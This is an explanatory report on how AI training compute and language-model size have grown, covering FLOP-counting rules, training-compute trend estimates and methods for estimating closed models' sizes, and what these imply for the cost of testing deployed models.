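# Growth in neural network compute and model size, and the cost of testing deployed models

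## What testing a model involves and what one test costs

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers, called parameters. A model's size is its number of parameters. The network converts an input, such as a passage of text, into numbers, then passes them through a stack of layers that combine them with the parameters by multiplication and addition to produce an output. Language models, the networks behind chatbots and coding assistants, read and write in tokens, each a word or a piece of a word. The network uses the tokens so far to compute a probability for every possible next token. Software then samples one according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again. A long answer takes thousands of these steps.

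Training sets a model's parameters. The developer feeds the network a large amount of text, measures how badly it predicts each next token, and shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. Running the trained model doesn't change its parameters. Both training and running a model are nearly all arithmetic, which engineers count in floating-point operations (FLOP). One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication. Training compute is the total FLOP used to train a model, and inference compute is the FLOP used to run it afterwards. *Trends in AI*, a dashboard that the nonprofit research institute Epoch AI updated in November 2026, estimates that training compute for frontier language models, the most capable of their time, has grown about fivefold a year since 2020.

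A large neural network's behaviour comes from training rather than from instructions written in advance, and inspecting its billions of parameters does not yet reliably predict what it will do. Developers, regulators and customers therefore mostly find out by trying the model.

### Evaluation, exhaustive testing and proof

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines evaluations as systematic assessments of a model's performance, capabilities, vulnerabilities or potential impacts, before or after deployment. An evaluator chooses tasks, has the model attempt them and scores the results. A benchmark is a fixed, shared set of tasks, and a run is one attempt at one task. Many current tasks need an agent, which is a model that works through many steps with tools such as a command line or a browser. A scaffold is the software that connects the model to those tools. Evaluators usually set a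 token budget, which is the number of tokens the model may use on a task before the software stops it.

A single failure in testing proves that the model can fail in that way. The failure rate is the probability that a randomly drawn use of the model goes wrong in some specified way. A thousand runs without a failure suggest that this rate is low, but only for uses that resemble the tests, and a sufficiently rare failure can easily be absent from all thousand.

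Exhaustive testing means trying every input a model could receive. Engineers can do this for a small digital circuit but not for a language model, because each added token multiplies the number of possible inputs by the size of the vocabulary.

Formal verification does not rely on trying out inputs. It proves mathematically that a network has a stated property for every input in a stated set, but guarantees nothing outside that set. The property must also be expressed in mathematics. That is easy enough for "the classification stays the same if no pixel changes by more than this amount", but so far it is not for "the model does not mislead its user". Evaluation therefore remains the working method for large language models.

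### Counting the arithmetic

Inside a layer, each parameter multiplies one incoming number, and the chip adds the product to a running sum. That makes two operations per parameter per token, so a model with *N* parameters needs about 2*N* FLOP for each token it processes. Training costs three times as much per token. How To Scale Your Model's *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a chapter of an engineering guide, derives the extra: after the ordinary pass forwards, training must work out how the error depends on each parameter (another 2*N*), and how it depends on each layer's inputs, so that the calculation can continue back to the layer before (2*N* more). With *D* training tokens:

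$$\text{training compute} \approx 6ND, \qquad \text{running the model} \approx 2N \text{ per token}$$

Both rules come from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020). The paper's *N* excludes the embedding tables, which convert tokens into numbers.

Many recent models are mixture-of-experts models, in which each layer contains many sub-networks, called experts, and a router sends each token through only a few of them. For these models, *N* in both formulas must also be restricted to the active parameters, which are those used to process a given token. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* is an open-weight model, meaning that anyone can download its parameters and run it. According to its model card, it has 2.8 trillion parameters, of which 104 billion are active, and it selects 16 of 896 experts for each token. Using the total would overstate the arithmetic by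 a factor of about 27.

The 6*ND* rule covers training on existing text. Developers now also train models by reinforcement learning, in which the model generates attempts at a problem and training strengthens whatever led to the better ones. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) counts 2*N* operations per token to generate each attempt, 2*N* for a reference copy of the model to process it, and the usual 6*N* for the training update. The total is 10*N* per generated token, and four tenths of that compute goes to running a model without training it.

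### Where the 2*N* rule fails

The rule leaves out attention, the step in each layer that lets a token draw on the tokens before it. The model compares each new token with the earlier ones, so this work grows with the length of the text. Kaplan and colleagues' fuller formula contains it:

$$C_{\text{forward}} \approx 2N + 2\, n_{\text{layer}}\, n_{\text{ctx}}\, d_{\text{model}}$$

Here *n*<sub>layer</sub> is the number of layers, *n*<sub>ctx</sub> the number of tokens in the context (the model's input text), and *d*<sub>model</sub> the width (how many numbers represent each token inside the network). They dropped the second term because their models mostly processed 1,024 tokens at a time, and at that length the term added little to the total. It was also small for GPT-3. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) puts attention at typically under 10% of the total for the models of that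 time.

Attention can now add significantly to a model's arithmetic. *How To Scale Your Model* puts the ratio of attention arithmetic to all other arithmetic in a typical design at about *T*/8*D*, where *T* is the context length and *D* (here only) is the width. At a width of about 8,000, attention requires more arithmetic than everything else combined once the context exceeds about 64,000 tokens. Kimi K3 accepts more than a million. Its designers avoided part of this arithmetic by using linear attention, a variant whose work per token does not grow with the length of the text, in 69 of its 93 layers, according to SemiAnalysis, a firm that tracks AI hardware.

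Caching causes the opposite error, an overestimate. A server can use a KV cache to keep the intermediate results for tokens it has already processed, and skip that arithmetic when the next request begins with the same text. Pope, Douglas and colleagues (2022), in *Efficiently Scaling Transformer Inference*, describe a chatbot on Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM that reads 64 new tokens, reuses 1,920 cached ones and writes 64 in reply. Multiplying 2*N* by all 2,048 tokens would overstate the new work sixteenfold. The overestimate is much larger for agents, because every step sends the whole history again. If an agent takes 100 steps and each adds 1,000 tokens, the requests contain about five million tokens in total, of which only 100,000 are new.

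Then there is hardware that sits waiting. To produce a token, a chip must fetch the active parameters from memory as well as multiply by them, and whichever takes longer sets the pace. Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, writes the time per token for a simple one-chip case as

$$\max\left(\frac{pN}{B},\ \frac{2Nb}{C}\right)$$

with *p* the bytes per parameter, *B* the memory bandwidth, *C* the chip's FLOP per second and *b* the number of requests it serves at once. The two terms are equal at *b* = *pC*/2*B*. For Nvidia's H100 chip, with two-byte parameters, 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP per second and 3.3 terabytes per second, that comes to about 300 requests. A chip serving a single request spends well under 1% of its time calculating.

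Evaluators with thousands of independent short tests can use hardware efficiently by running them in large batches. Pope and colleagues reached 73% of peak arithmetic speed on offline work of this kind, with 1,984 input tokens and 64 output tokens per example. Tests that require long outputs are less efficient because a model can process input tokens in parallel but must generate output tokens one at a time. Erdil estimates that generating text uses the hardware three to five times less efficiently than reading it, even for short texts.

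Long contexts are expensive because the chip must also fetch the cache for every new token, and each request has its own cache. For Mistral Large 2, a model with 123 billion parameters, Erdil calculates that each new token requires 36 gigabytes of cache reads at 100,000 tokens of context. On H100s rented at $2 an hour, those reads cost $6.06 per million tokens written. By the 2*N* arithmetic, at the chip's rated speed, the same million tokens would cost about 14 cents. When memory traffic is counted as well as arithmetic, attention also overtakes the parameters at a far shorter context than *T*/8*D* implies. *Kinetics* (2025) finds that for answers longer than 4,096 tokens, attention uses 10 to 1,000 times as many resources as the parameters do.

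Even detailed recent counts tend to include only arithmetic. *What Does a Token Cost?* (2026) itemises attention, routing and vocabulary calculations separately but excludes memory movement and communication between chips. This omission has become more serious because memory bandwidth doubled only about every 4.1 years while computing speed doubled every 2.3, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware*. So 2*N* is a decent estimate of the arithmetic for new tokens in short texts, but as an estimate of the cost of a long agent run it can be wrong by one or two orders of magnitude.

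### The cost identity

The cost of evaluating a model breaks down as follows:

> **cost = model versions × tests × repeats × tokens per test × FLOP per token × price per FLOP + human labour**

The product includes model versions because an update changes the parameters, and results for the old model may not hold for the new one. It includes repeats because software draws tokens at random, so the same task can succeed on one run and fail on the next. FLOP per token is 2*N*, with the corrections above. The price per FLOP includes the cost of idle hardware, so an operation on a chip that calculates a tenth of the time costs ten times as much as on one that is always busy. Labour covers writing the tasks, building the software around them, checking the scoring and reviewing what the model did. It is outside the product because cheaper chips do not reduce it, though it does grow with the number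 of tests.

The other factors multiply, so if any two of them each rise tenfold, the bill rises a hundredfold. Outside evaluators pay a price per token, which combines the last two factors. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2026) calculates the cost of a benchmark by multiplying the input, output, reasoning and cached tokens used by their prices, because the price of a token is misleading by itself. A reasoning model can cost less per token but more per benchmark, since it writes out long working before it answers.

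*GIM* (2026) is a benchmark of 820 prompts that each combine several cognitive domains. Evaluating one model at one setting, with each prompt run five times, took about 56 million tokens on average, or about 13,700 per run. Developers rarely publish the parameter counts of closed models, so *GIM* assumes 10<sup>11</sup> active parameters as representative. On that assumption, the evaluation took about 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP. This figure excludes failed calls, discarded trial runs and the tokens other models used to judge the answers, so the real total was higher.

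| Factor | *GIM*, one model at one setting | 1,000 long agent tests on Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Model versions | 1 | 1 |
| Tests | 820 | 1,000 |
| Repeats | 5 | 1 |
| Tokens per run | about 13,700 | 1,000,000 |
| FLOP per token | 2 × 10<sup>11</sup> | 2.1 × 10<sup>11</sup> |
| Total FLOP | 1.1 × 10<sup>19</sup> | 2.1 × 10<sup>20</sup> |

### A test suite beside a training run

The right-hand column shows a hypothetical, heavy suite of a thousand tests, each using a million tokens, for a total of a billion tokens. Kimi K3 has 104 billion active parameters, so it needs about 2 × 10<sup>11</sup> FLOP per token, or about 2 × 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP for the suite. At the H100's rated speed, this would take 58 chip-hours and cost roughly $116 at Erdil's rental price. At a tenth of the rated speed, it would cost under $1,200.

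The largest training run that Epoch AI knows of, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. The test suite uses 0.4 millionths of that.

The comparison uses two different models, which makes testing's share of compute look somewhat too small. For a single model, testing takes 2*N* × test tokens and training takes 6*N* × training tokens, so the parameter count cancels and the ratio is test tokens divided by three times training tokens. If a developer trained a model on 30 trillion tokens, a billion test tokens would take one part in 90,000 of its training compute, which is much more than a millionth but still very little.

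Testing takes little compute compared with training, even allowing for the failures of the 2*N* rule. Under the *T*/8*D* rule, the arithmetic would rise about eighteenfold if Kimi K3 used ordinary attention in every layer and kept the full million tokens in context. The training figure is uncertain too. Where a developer publishes little, Epoch AI's *Estimation* describes multiplying the number of chips by the training time, their peak speed and an assumed utilisation, typically 30–50%. Epoch AI's most speculative estimates have a margin of error of a factor of 31 in either direction. If the Grok 4 figure were too high by that factor and the attention penalty applied in full, the suite would still take about 1/4,000 of the compute used for the training run.

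Running a finite set of tests once on one model takes little compute compared with frontier training. Matching the compute of the Grok 4 training run would take 2.4 billion of these million-token tests, and people would have to write them and check the results. Growth in training compute therefore does not by itself make testing unaffordable. If testing is hard to afford, the reason must be another term in the identity: the number of tests needed to catch a rare failure, how often the model changes, the length of each run, the price evaluators pay per token, or the cost of staff.

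## How training compute has grown

Developers have never reported training compute in a standard way, so researchers estimate it model by model. Their estimates of how fast it has grown differ widely, mostly because they include different models.

### From the 2018 estimate to the current series

The best-known early estimate is OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, which Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez published in 2018. They picked 15 well-known systems that had used a lot of compute for their time and were documented well enough to calculate it. Between AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, and AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing program from 2017, training compute rose 300,000-fold. It doubled every 3.4 months, or grew roughly tenfold a year. An addendum extended the series back to 1959 and showed that compute doubled about every two years before 2012, close to the pace of Moore's law (the rule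 that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years).

Amodei and Hernandez counted operations where they could. AlexNet needed about 0.75 billion multiply-adds to process an image, each counted as two FLOP, and training takes three times as many. Over 90 passes through 1.2 million images, the total is just under 5 × 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP. Where a paper lacked such details, they estimated compute from the hardware and the training time, usually assuming 33% utilisation. AlexNet trained on two graphics cards for five to six days, which also gives 5 × 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP. For the five systems where they show both calculations, the larger estimate is at most about one and a half times the smaller.

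The individual estimates have proved more reliable than the trend. If compute had kept doubling every 3.4 months, the largest runs of late 2026 would use around 4 × 10<sup>32</sup> FLOP, several hundred thousand times as much as any known run.

Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022), in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, collected training compute figures for 123 systems and fitted straight lines to their logarithms. Before 2010, compute doubled about every 21 months. After 2010, as deep learning (the training of networks with many layers) took hold, it doubled about every six months. In late 2015, starting with AlphaGo, companies began training some models with far more compute than the rest, and compute within that group doubled about every ten months. This large-scale trend is the paper's weakest result. It rests on 16 models, the interval for its doubling time runs from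 7.7 to 17.1 months, and the researchers chose the models by intuition before justifying the choice with a statistical threshold.

Fitting a single line from the ordinary models of 2012 to AlphaGo Zero counts the jump between the two groups as steady growth, which makes the rate estimated in 2018 look too fast. The same jump can also make growth seem to stop. In a 2021 analysis cited by Sevilla and colleagues, Lyzhov argued that growth had stalled, since GPT-3, the most compute-intensive model of 2020, used only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero.

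By May 2024, Epoch AI had three times as many compute estimates. It defined frontier models as those in the top ten by training compute at release. Their compute grew 5.3-fold a year from 2010 to 2024, but only 4.2-fold a year after about 2018. The 4.2-fold figure excludes two AlphaGo systems, which used most of their compute to simulate games. If they are included, the best fit gives a recent rate of 3.3-fold a year. One possible reason for the slowdown is that early experiments were small compared with the hardware available, so growth was easy until runs passed about 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP and needed large dedicated clusters. Epoch AI is not confident in this explanation.

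Training compute for language models grew much faster, about 9.5-fold a year from 2017, because they started far behind the frontier. After they caught up in mid-2020, compute for the largest of them grew about fivefold a year. The institute checked these growth rates by extrapolating from GPT-3's 3 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP to the release of GPT-4 in March 2023. Fourfold annual growth predicts 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP and fivefold growth predicts 3 × 10<sup>25</sup>, while the institute's estimate for GPT-4 is 2 × 10<sup>25</sup>. The fit is good partly because the rates were estimated using data that included the later models. Estimates from pre-GPT-3 data would have ranged from threefold to sevenfold growth a year.

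The training compute of frontier language models has doubled every 5.2 months since 2020, according to Epoch AI's data as of November 2026. This is about fivefold growth a year, with a 90% interval of four- to sixfold. Among the five largest models, training compute has increased about 10,000-fold over the period.

| Source | Models and period | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
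| Sevilla and colleagues | All models, 1952–2010 | 21.3 months | 1.5× |
| OpenAI | Selected large results, 2012–2018 | 3.4 months | about 11× |
| Sevilla and colleagues | Regular-scale models, 2010–2022 | 5.7 months | 4.3× |
| Sevilla and colleagues | Large-scale models, 2015–2022 | 9.9 months | 2.3× |
| Epoch AI | Top ten by compute, 2018–2024 | 5.8 months | 4.2× |
| Epoch AI | Frontier language models, 2020–2026 | 5.2 months | 5× |

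### Estimating what developers do not disclose

Epoch AI also prefers counting operations because the hardware method requires a guess at utilisation, though the guess is often accurate enough. For example, OpenAI reported that its image model iGPT-L took roughly 2,500 days of computing on one Nvidia V100 chip. At the V100's peak of 1.25 × 10<sup>14</sup> FLOP per second and 30% utilisation, that comes to 8.1 × 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP. This estimate also assumes a particular number format, since chips run faster with less precise numbers.

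Some developers disclose neither a model's architecture nor the hardware used to train it. Epoch AI can estimate such a model's training compute from its benchmark scores. For each benchmark, it fits a curve of score against compute using models whose training compute is known, then reads off the compute that would normally produce the unknown model's score. The method overestimates compute for models with unusually good training recipes, because they score higher than other models trained with the same compute. Epoch AI reduces this error by fitting the curve only to models of similar efficiency. It also warns against using these estimates to study how compute affects benchmark scores, which would be circular.

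Each estimate has a confidence label that indicates its 90% interval. The interval extends a factor of 3 in either direction for "confident" estimates, a factor of 10 for "likely" ones and a factor of 31 for "speculative" ones. The GPT-4 estimate is labeled "speculative" because it relies on secondhand reports of the hardware and training time.

Such errors distort a growth rate less than the figure for one model. Suppose a series shows compute growing fivefold a year for six years, but its last value is three times too high. The true rate is then about 4.2-fold a year. If the last value is ten times too high, the true rate is about 3.4-fold. Independent errors partly cancel when there are many models, but a shared error, such as a wrong assumption about every closed model of a given year, does not. The most recent part of the series is the most exposed to shared errors because data on closed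 frontier models is limited after early 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

### The largest known run

The largest known training run is now that of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. It used nearly an octillion (10<sup>27</sup>) calculations, compared with 18 quintillion (1.8 × 10<sup>19</sup>) for GPT-1 in 2018, according to New York Times figures reported by Parekh (2026) in *AI*. GPT-6 Astra's total is about twice the figure for Grok 4.

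OpenAI's statements about its hardware make the number plausible. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* quotes the company's president, Greg Brockman, as saying that this was its first run on more than 100,000 chips. The chips were from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, and each peaks at about 2.5 × 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP per second in 16-bit arithmetic. At 30–50% utilisation, 100,000 of them would take three to five months to perform 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP.

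Larger training runs may already have finished. SpaceX said in a May stock-market filing, quoted by Willison (2026), that it was training Grok 5 at its Colossus 2 data centre in Memphis. Epoch AI estimates that site's capacity at 1.5 million H100 equivalents, the largest known. If the whole site trained one model at 40% utilisation, it could match GPT-6 Astra's training compute in under three weeks.

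### More chips, longer runs and better chips

To find where the growth came from, Epoch AI fitted a separate trend to each of the four factors in the hardware method (chips, time, peak speed and utilisation) for the largest models since 2018. The number of chips grew 1.69-fold a year, training time 1.53-fold and the speed of each chip 1.41-fold. Utilisation may have improved about 1.1-fold a year, but only 22 models had the data. The three main rates multiply to about 3.6, below the 4.2 that Epoch AI measured directly. The gap comes from missing data, such as models with a known training time but no chip count. For models with data on all three factors, the product grew 4.3-fold a year. On a logarithmic scale, extra chips account for about two fifths of the growth and longer runs for a third.

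The growth can also be split by money. On Epoch AI's figures, the cost of frontier training runs rises 3.5-fold a year, and each dollar spent on AI chips buys 1.49 times as much performance as the year before:

$$3.5 \times 1.49 \approx 5.2$$

This agrees with the fivefold growth in compute, and on a logarithmic scale spending accounts for about three quarters of the growth. The agreement is reassuring, but less so than a match between independent measurements, because the cost and compute estimates draw on the same records of chips and training times. The periods also differ, since the 1.49 figure covers the years since 2023. Most of that gain came after mid-2024, when buyers moved to Blackwell chips.

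### What could slow the growth

Run length has an economic limit. Suppose a developer wants a model by a fixed date and settles its chips and methods when training begins. Starting earlier gives more time, but with worse chips and worse algorithms. If these improve together at a rate *g*, a run of length *L* delivers effective compute proportional to

$$L\,e^{-gL}$$

which is greatest at *L* = 1/*g*. Epoch AI puts algorithmic progress at threefold a year and hardware price-performance at 1.35-fold. Then *g* = ln 3 + ln 1.35 ≈ 1.40 per year, and the best length is 8.6 months, which is the institute's own median. Its 90% interval is 6.1 to 14.2 months. Since 2020, runs for the largest language models have lengthened about 1.4-fold a year, and at that pace they reach the limit around May 2027 (90% interval: August 2025 to September 2029). Without that contribution, fivefold growth would fall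 to about 3.6-fold, unless developers added chips faster to compensate.

The computing power of all AI chips sold per quarter grew roughly sixfold in 2023, but has grown only about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI. The leading developers have increased their computing power faster than the industry as a whole by taking a larger share of the chips. OpenAI's data centre capacity rose from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 at the end of 2025, which Epoch AI converts to about fourfold growth a year in computing power. By then, OpenAI and Anthropic together probably had 15–20% of the world's working AI compute. If they started from 20% and their compute quadrupled each year while the world total tripled, they would hold about 80% within five years. After that, their compute could hardly grow faster than chip production.

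Power and construction limit the capacity of each site. Epoch AI found that the capacity of the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown about 3.3-fold a year. Meta's planned Hyperion site should reach 3.7 million H100 equivalents by January 2028, which would be growth of only about 2.2-fold a year from Colossus 2 today. However, another site could overtake Hyperion, or a developer could spread a training run over several sites. A gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build, so data centres not yet planned can add very little to the training runs of 2027 or early 2028.

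Finance could also limit growth. Training Grok 4 cost around $500 million, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). If the cost of a record run grew 3.5-fold a year, it would reach about $260 billion in mid-2030. In a May 2026 article, Epoch AI put total capital spending on AI at close to $1 trillion a year and noted that it already consumed most of the operating profits of the cloud companies leading the construction. Once the top developers have used up the rest of the world's compute, fourfold annual growth would require that spending to more than double every year. The article concludes that the scaling of compute is "not sustainable unless the world fundamentally changes soon". On its dashboard, however, Epoch AI expects current trends to continue through 2030.

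### Whether it has already slowed

GPT-5, released in August 2025, probably used less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5. No earlier GPT model had done that. Epoch AI noted at the time that most state-of-the-art models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 had used less than three times its compute. It expected the dip to be temporary and predicted that GPT-6 would probably need more compute than GPT-4.5. The compute figure for GPT-6 Astra fits that prediction.

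A recovery in model size is weaker evidence that growth has returned to its old pace. OpenAI used to increase training compute about 100-fold with each whole version number. GPT-6 Astra came two versions and about three and a half years after GPT-4 and used roughly 50 times as much compute, an increase of about threefold a year. Measured from GPT-3, the rate is a little under fourfold a year. If the newspaper's figure is three times too low, growth since GPT-4 was about fourfold a year.

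Spending on compute is still growing fast. *Our latest work*, Epoch AI's running list of its findings, puts the growth in compute spending at fourfold a year for Anthropic and threefold for OpenAI. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. The largest disclosed or estimated training runs have probably grown three- to fourfold a year since 2023, slower than the headline trend, while developers' capacity to train larger models has kept rising. A fivefold rate remains possible because so few figures are available for closed models.

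### Compute beyond pre-training

Until 2024, most training compute went to pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict a large body of text. All later training, including reinforcement learning, is called post-training. Most language models used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training, according to Epoch AI. Around September 2024, developers found ways to improve models with far more reinforcement learning. Epoch AI roughly estimates that the new methods let a developer get the same performance with about a tenth of the pre-training compute. In its example, a developer that spends $2 million on post-training needs $20 million of pre-training instead of $200 million.

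That explains how GPT-5 could outperform GPT-4.5 on many tasks with less compute. It also makes training compute a poorer guide to what a model can do. Grok 4 used more pre-training data than any earlier model, but Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that it did not appear markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4.

Reinforcement learning used so little compute at first that it could grow very quickly, by one estimate tenfold every four months. Epoch AI pointed out in September 2025 that this could not last much more than a year, because post-training would soon make up a large part of the whole budget. A FLOP total also understates the chip time that reinforcement learning takes. Much of the work is generating text, which uses chips inefficiently, so *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu,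 2026) assumes lower utilisation for reinforcement learning than for pre-training.

It is also unclear what to include in the total. If a large model writes the training data for a smaller one, the smaller model's training compute could reasonably include some of the larger one's, which complicates any law that sets a threshold in FLOP. Counting only the final training run also leaves out experiments, which is a bigger omission. Denain and Wu compared the estimated cost of final training runs with all spending on research compute at three companies. Final runs accounted for 9.6% of that spending at OpenAI in 2024, 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax. The last two are Chinese developers whose stock-market filings disclosed their research spending. Final runs probably account for a larger share of FLOP than of spending, because experiments tend to leave chips idle more often.

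Compute for running models is also growing quickly, and developers can use more of it per answer to improve results. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Agents depend on memory and communication between chips as well as arithmetic, so better hardware designs can make the capacity to run them grow faster than FLOP per second.

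How developers divide up training compute affects how much compute testing takes. OpenAI put more post-training into GPT-5 than into GPT-4.5 but built it on a smaller model. A smaller model needs fewer FLOP per token during testing, however much compute its training took.

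## How model size has grown, and what it does to the cost per token

AlexNet (2012) had about 60 million parameters. It used 0.75 billion multiply-adds per image, or about 12 per parameter, because an image network reuses many of its parameters on each patch of the picture. Its parameter count was therefore a poor guide to the compute needed to run it. A language model's compute per token is much more closely tied to its number of active parameters.

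OpenAI's GPT-1 had 117 million parameters in 2018. *Frontier language models have become much smaller* (Erdil, 2024) gives 175 billion for GPT-3 two years later and an estimated 1.8 trillion for GPT-4 in March 2023. Parameter count therefore grew by a factor of 1,500 from GPT-1 to GPT-3, then by a factor of ten from GPT-3 to GPT-4 over two years and nine months, or about 2.3-fold a year.

OpenAI has never confirmed GPT-4's size. According to details SemiAnalysis published in 2023, GPT-4 is a mixture-of-experts model that uses about 280 billion parameters per token. If so, it needs only about 1.6 times as much arithmetic per token as GPT-3, which used all of its parameters for every token.

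### The reversal of 2023 and 2024

In December 2024, Erdil estimated that GPT-4o had about 200 billion parameters and Claude 3.5 Sonnet about 400 billion, and that models had shrunk close to tenfold overall since GPT-4. If the largest models had kept growing 2.3-fold a year, they would have had around eight trillion parameters by then. Open-weight models, whose sizes are public, had shrunk too. Mistral Large 2 (123 billion) and Llama 3.3 (70 billion) both outperformed the original GPT-4 on an index that combines many benchmarks.

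The main cause Erdil gives is demand. Over its lifetime, a model takes roughly

$$6ND + 2NT$$

Training a model with *N* parameters on *D* tokens and then running it takes about 6*ND* + 2*NT* FLOP, where *T* is the number of tokens it processes for users. Until GPT-4, developers chose *N* and *D* to get the most capability from their training compute, the first term. After ChatGPT, *T* became so large that inference compute, the second term, could rival training compute. Developers can reduce inference compute by making *N* smaller, and recover the lost capability by raising *D*, a practice called overtraining. Meta trained Llama 3 70B on about 15 trillion tokens, compared with two trillion for Llama 2 70B. Training compute rose more than sevenfold, while inference compute per token barely changed.

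Developers also used distillation, which means training a small model to match a larger one, for example on text the larger one generated. Erdil thinks GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were probably both distilled from larger models.

Kaplan and colleagues concluded in 2020 that the best model size grows as the 0.73 power of training compute, so most extra compute should go into more parameters. In 2022, DeepMind researchers corrected this with their Chinchilla model, finding that parameters and training tokens should grow in equal proportion, at roughly 20 tokens per parameter. By that rule, the 3 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP used to train GPT-3 would have suited a model of about 50 billion parameters.

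Longer reasoning gave developers another reason to keep models small. A chatbot used to need to generate text only as fast as people read, but a model that writes ten hidden tokens for each one the user sees has to be much faster, and smaller models generate text faster. Developers could also use compute to generate better training data instead of training a larger model.

Erdil inferred these causes from prices, timing and published research, since developers rarely explain why they chose a model's size. The Chinchilla correction could happen only once, but the other causes still apply. However, he expected demand to grow more slowly than it did just after GPT-4.

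### More parameters for the same arithmetic

Mixture of experts lets developers increase a model's size without increasing its running cost. DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model from December 2024, has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion per token. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 has a similar design, but with 384 experts in each layer instead of 256, and still uses eight at a time. According to its technical report, *Kimi K2* (2025), the model has 1.04 trillion parameters, 54% more than DeepSeek-V3, but uses 32.6 billion per token, 13% fewer.

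Moonshot AI based this choice on small training experiments that held the number of active experts at eight and varied the total. More experts consistently gave a lower loss (the error in predicting text) for the same compute. A model with 8 times as many experts as it activates needed 1.69 times as much compute to reach a given loss as a model with a ratio of 48, while a model with a ratio of 32 needed only 1.15 times as much. The gains shrink as the ratio rises, and the infrastructure becomes more complicated, so the team stopped at 48. Kimi K3 has a ratio of 56.

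Other developers have made the same trade-off. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a South Korean model whose designers raised the number of experts from 192 to 256 while keeping the active parameters at 33 billion.

Attention can undo some of the saving. Each layer of DeepSeek-V3 has 128 attention heads, which are parallel copies of the attention step, while Kimi K2 has 64 per layer. With 128,000 tokens of context, doubling Kimi K2's heads to 128 would have increased the arithmetic of running it by 83% and lowered its loss by only 0.5–1.2%. In a long agent test, doubling the heads would add almost as much arithmetic as doubling the active parameters.

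### Estimating the size of closed models

Erdil estimated the size of GPT-4o from its speed and price. OpenAI served it at 100–150 tokens per second and charged $10 per million output tokens. GPT-4 Turbo ran at no more than 55 tokens per second and cost $30, and the original GPT-4 cost $60. He then modelled how fast and how cheaply Nvidia H200 chips, at $3 an hour, could serve GPT-4 and scaled-down versions of it. GPT-4o's speed and price fitted a model about an eighth of GPT-4's size, an estimate he thought could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

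The method needs an assumption about profit margins. Claude 3.5 Sonnet ran at about 60 tokens per second and cost $15 per million output tokens. A very well optimised service might have broken even at that price with a model as large as GPT-4. Erdil estimated that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had 400 billion parameters, partly by assuming that Anthropic charged well above cost. Moonshot AI also charges $15 per million output tokens for Kimi K3, which has seven times as many parameters as Erdil's estimate for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

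Another method measures how many obscure facts a model can recall. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) starts from earlier findings that a network stores about two to four bits of factual knowledge per parameter. Better training can fit more reasoning skill into a small network, but facts such as the year a minor museum opened can't be derived by reasoning, so the network has to store them.

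Li assembled 1,400 questions in seven tiers of obscurity and later dropped 89, mostly because of ambiguous names. Some questions are about when an institution was founded, and others are about a named computer scientist's field and one associated paper, system, institution or co-author. Li tested 93 open-weight models of known size, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, and found that each tenfold increase in size added about 15.9 percentage points of accuracy. One can then use the fitted line to estimate a closed model's size from its accuracy.

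When Li predicted the size of each open model from the other 92, the median error was a factor of 1.48. The 90% band extends a factor of 3.2 in either direction, which is wider than the uncertainty Li attributes to the price method. A change of one percentage point in accuracy changes the estimate by about 16%, so a model that declines to answer looks smaller than it is. Li estimates that Claude Opus 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8 have about 1.3 trillion, 538 billion and 236 billion parameters, respectively, but attributes the apparent decrease to more frequent refusals and treats such figures as lower bounds. Estimates above a trillion parameters are even less certain because they rest on only two models of known size.

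Newer models do not seem to store more facts per parameter than older ones. In Li's data, accuracy at a given size rose by 0.13 percentage points a month, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, so it is reasonable to compare models from different years, including GPT-4 and GPT-4o. GPT-4 answered 68.6% of the questions correctly and GPT-4o 65.4%. On Li's line, those scores correspond to about 620 and 390 billion parameters, a 1.6-fold reduction, whereas the estimates of 1.8 trillion and 200 billion imply a ninefold one. If the two errors are independent, the ratio is uncertain by a factor of about five either way, so a ninefold reduction falls just outside the range. There is good evidence that models shrank, but a tenfold reduction is less well supported.

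Another drawback of using the recall method to estimate testing costs is that, for mixture-of-experts models, recall is a better guide to total size than to active size. Total parameters explain 67% of the variation in accuracy among these models and active parameters only 41%, presumably because facts are spread across all the experts.

### Growth since 2024

Erdil expected models to grow again. He gave an 80% chance that most next-generation models, due in the first half of 2025, would have more parameters than GPT-4, and a 60% chance that sizes would then grow less than tenfold over three years.

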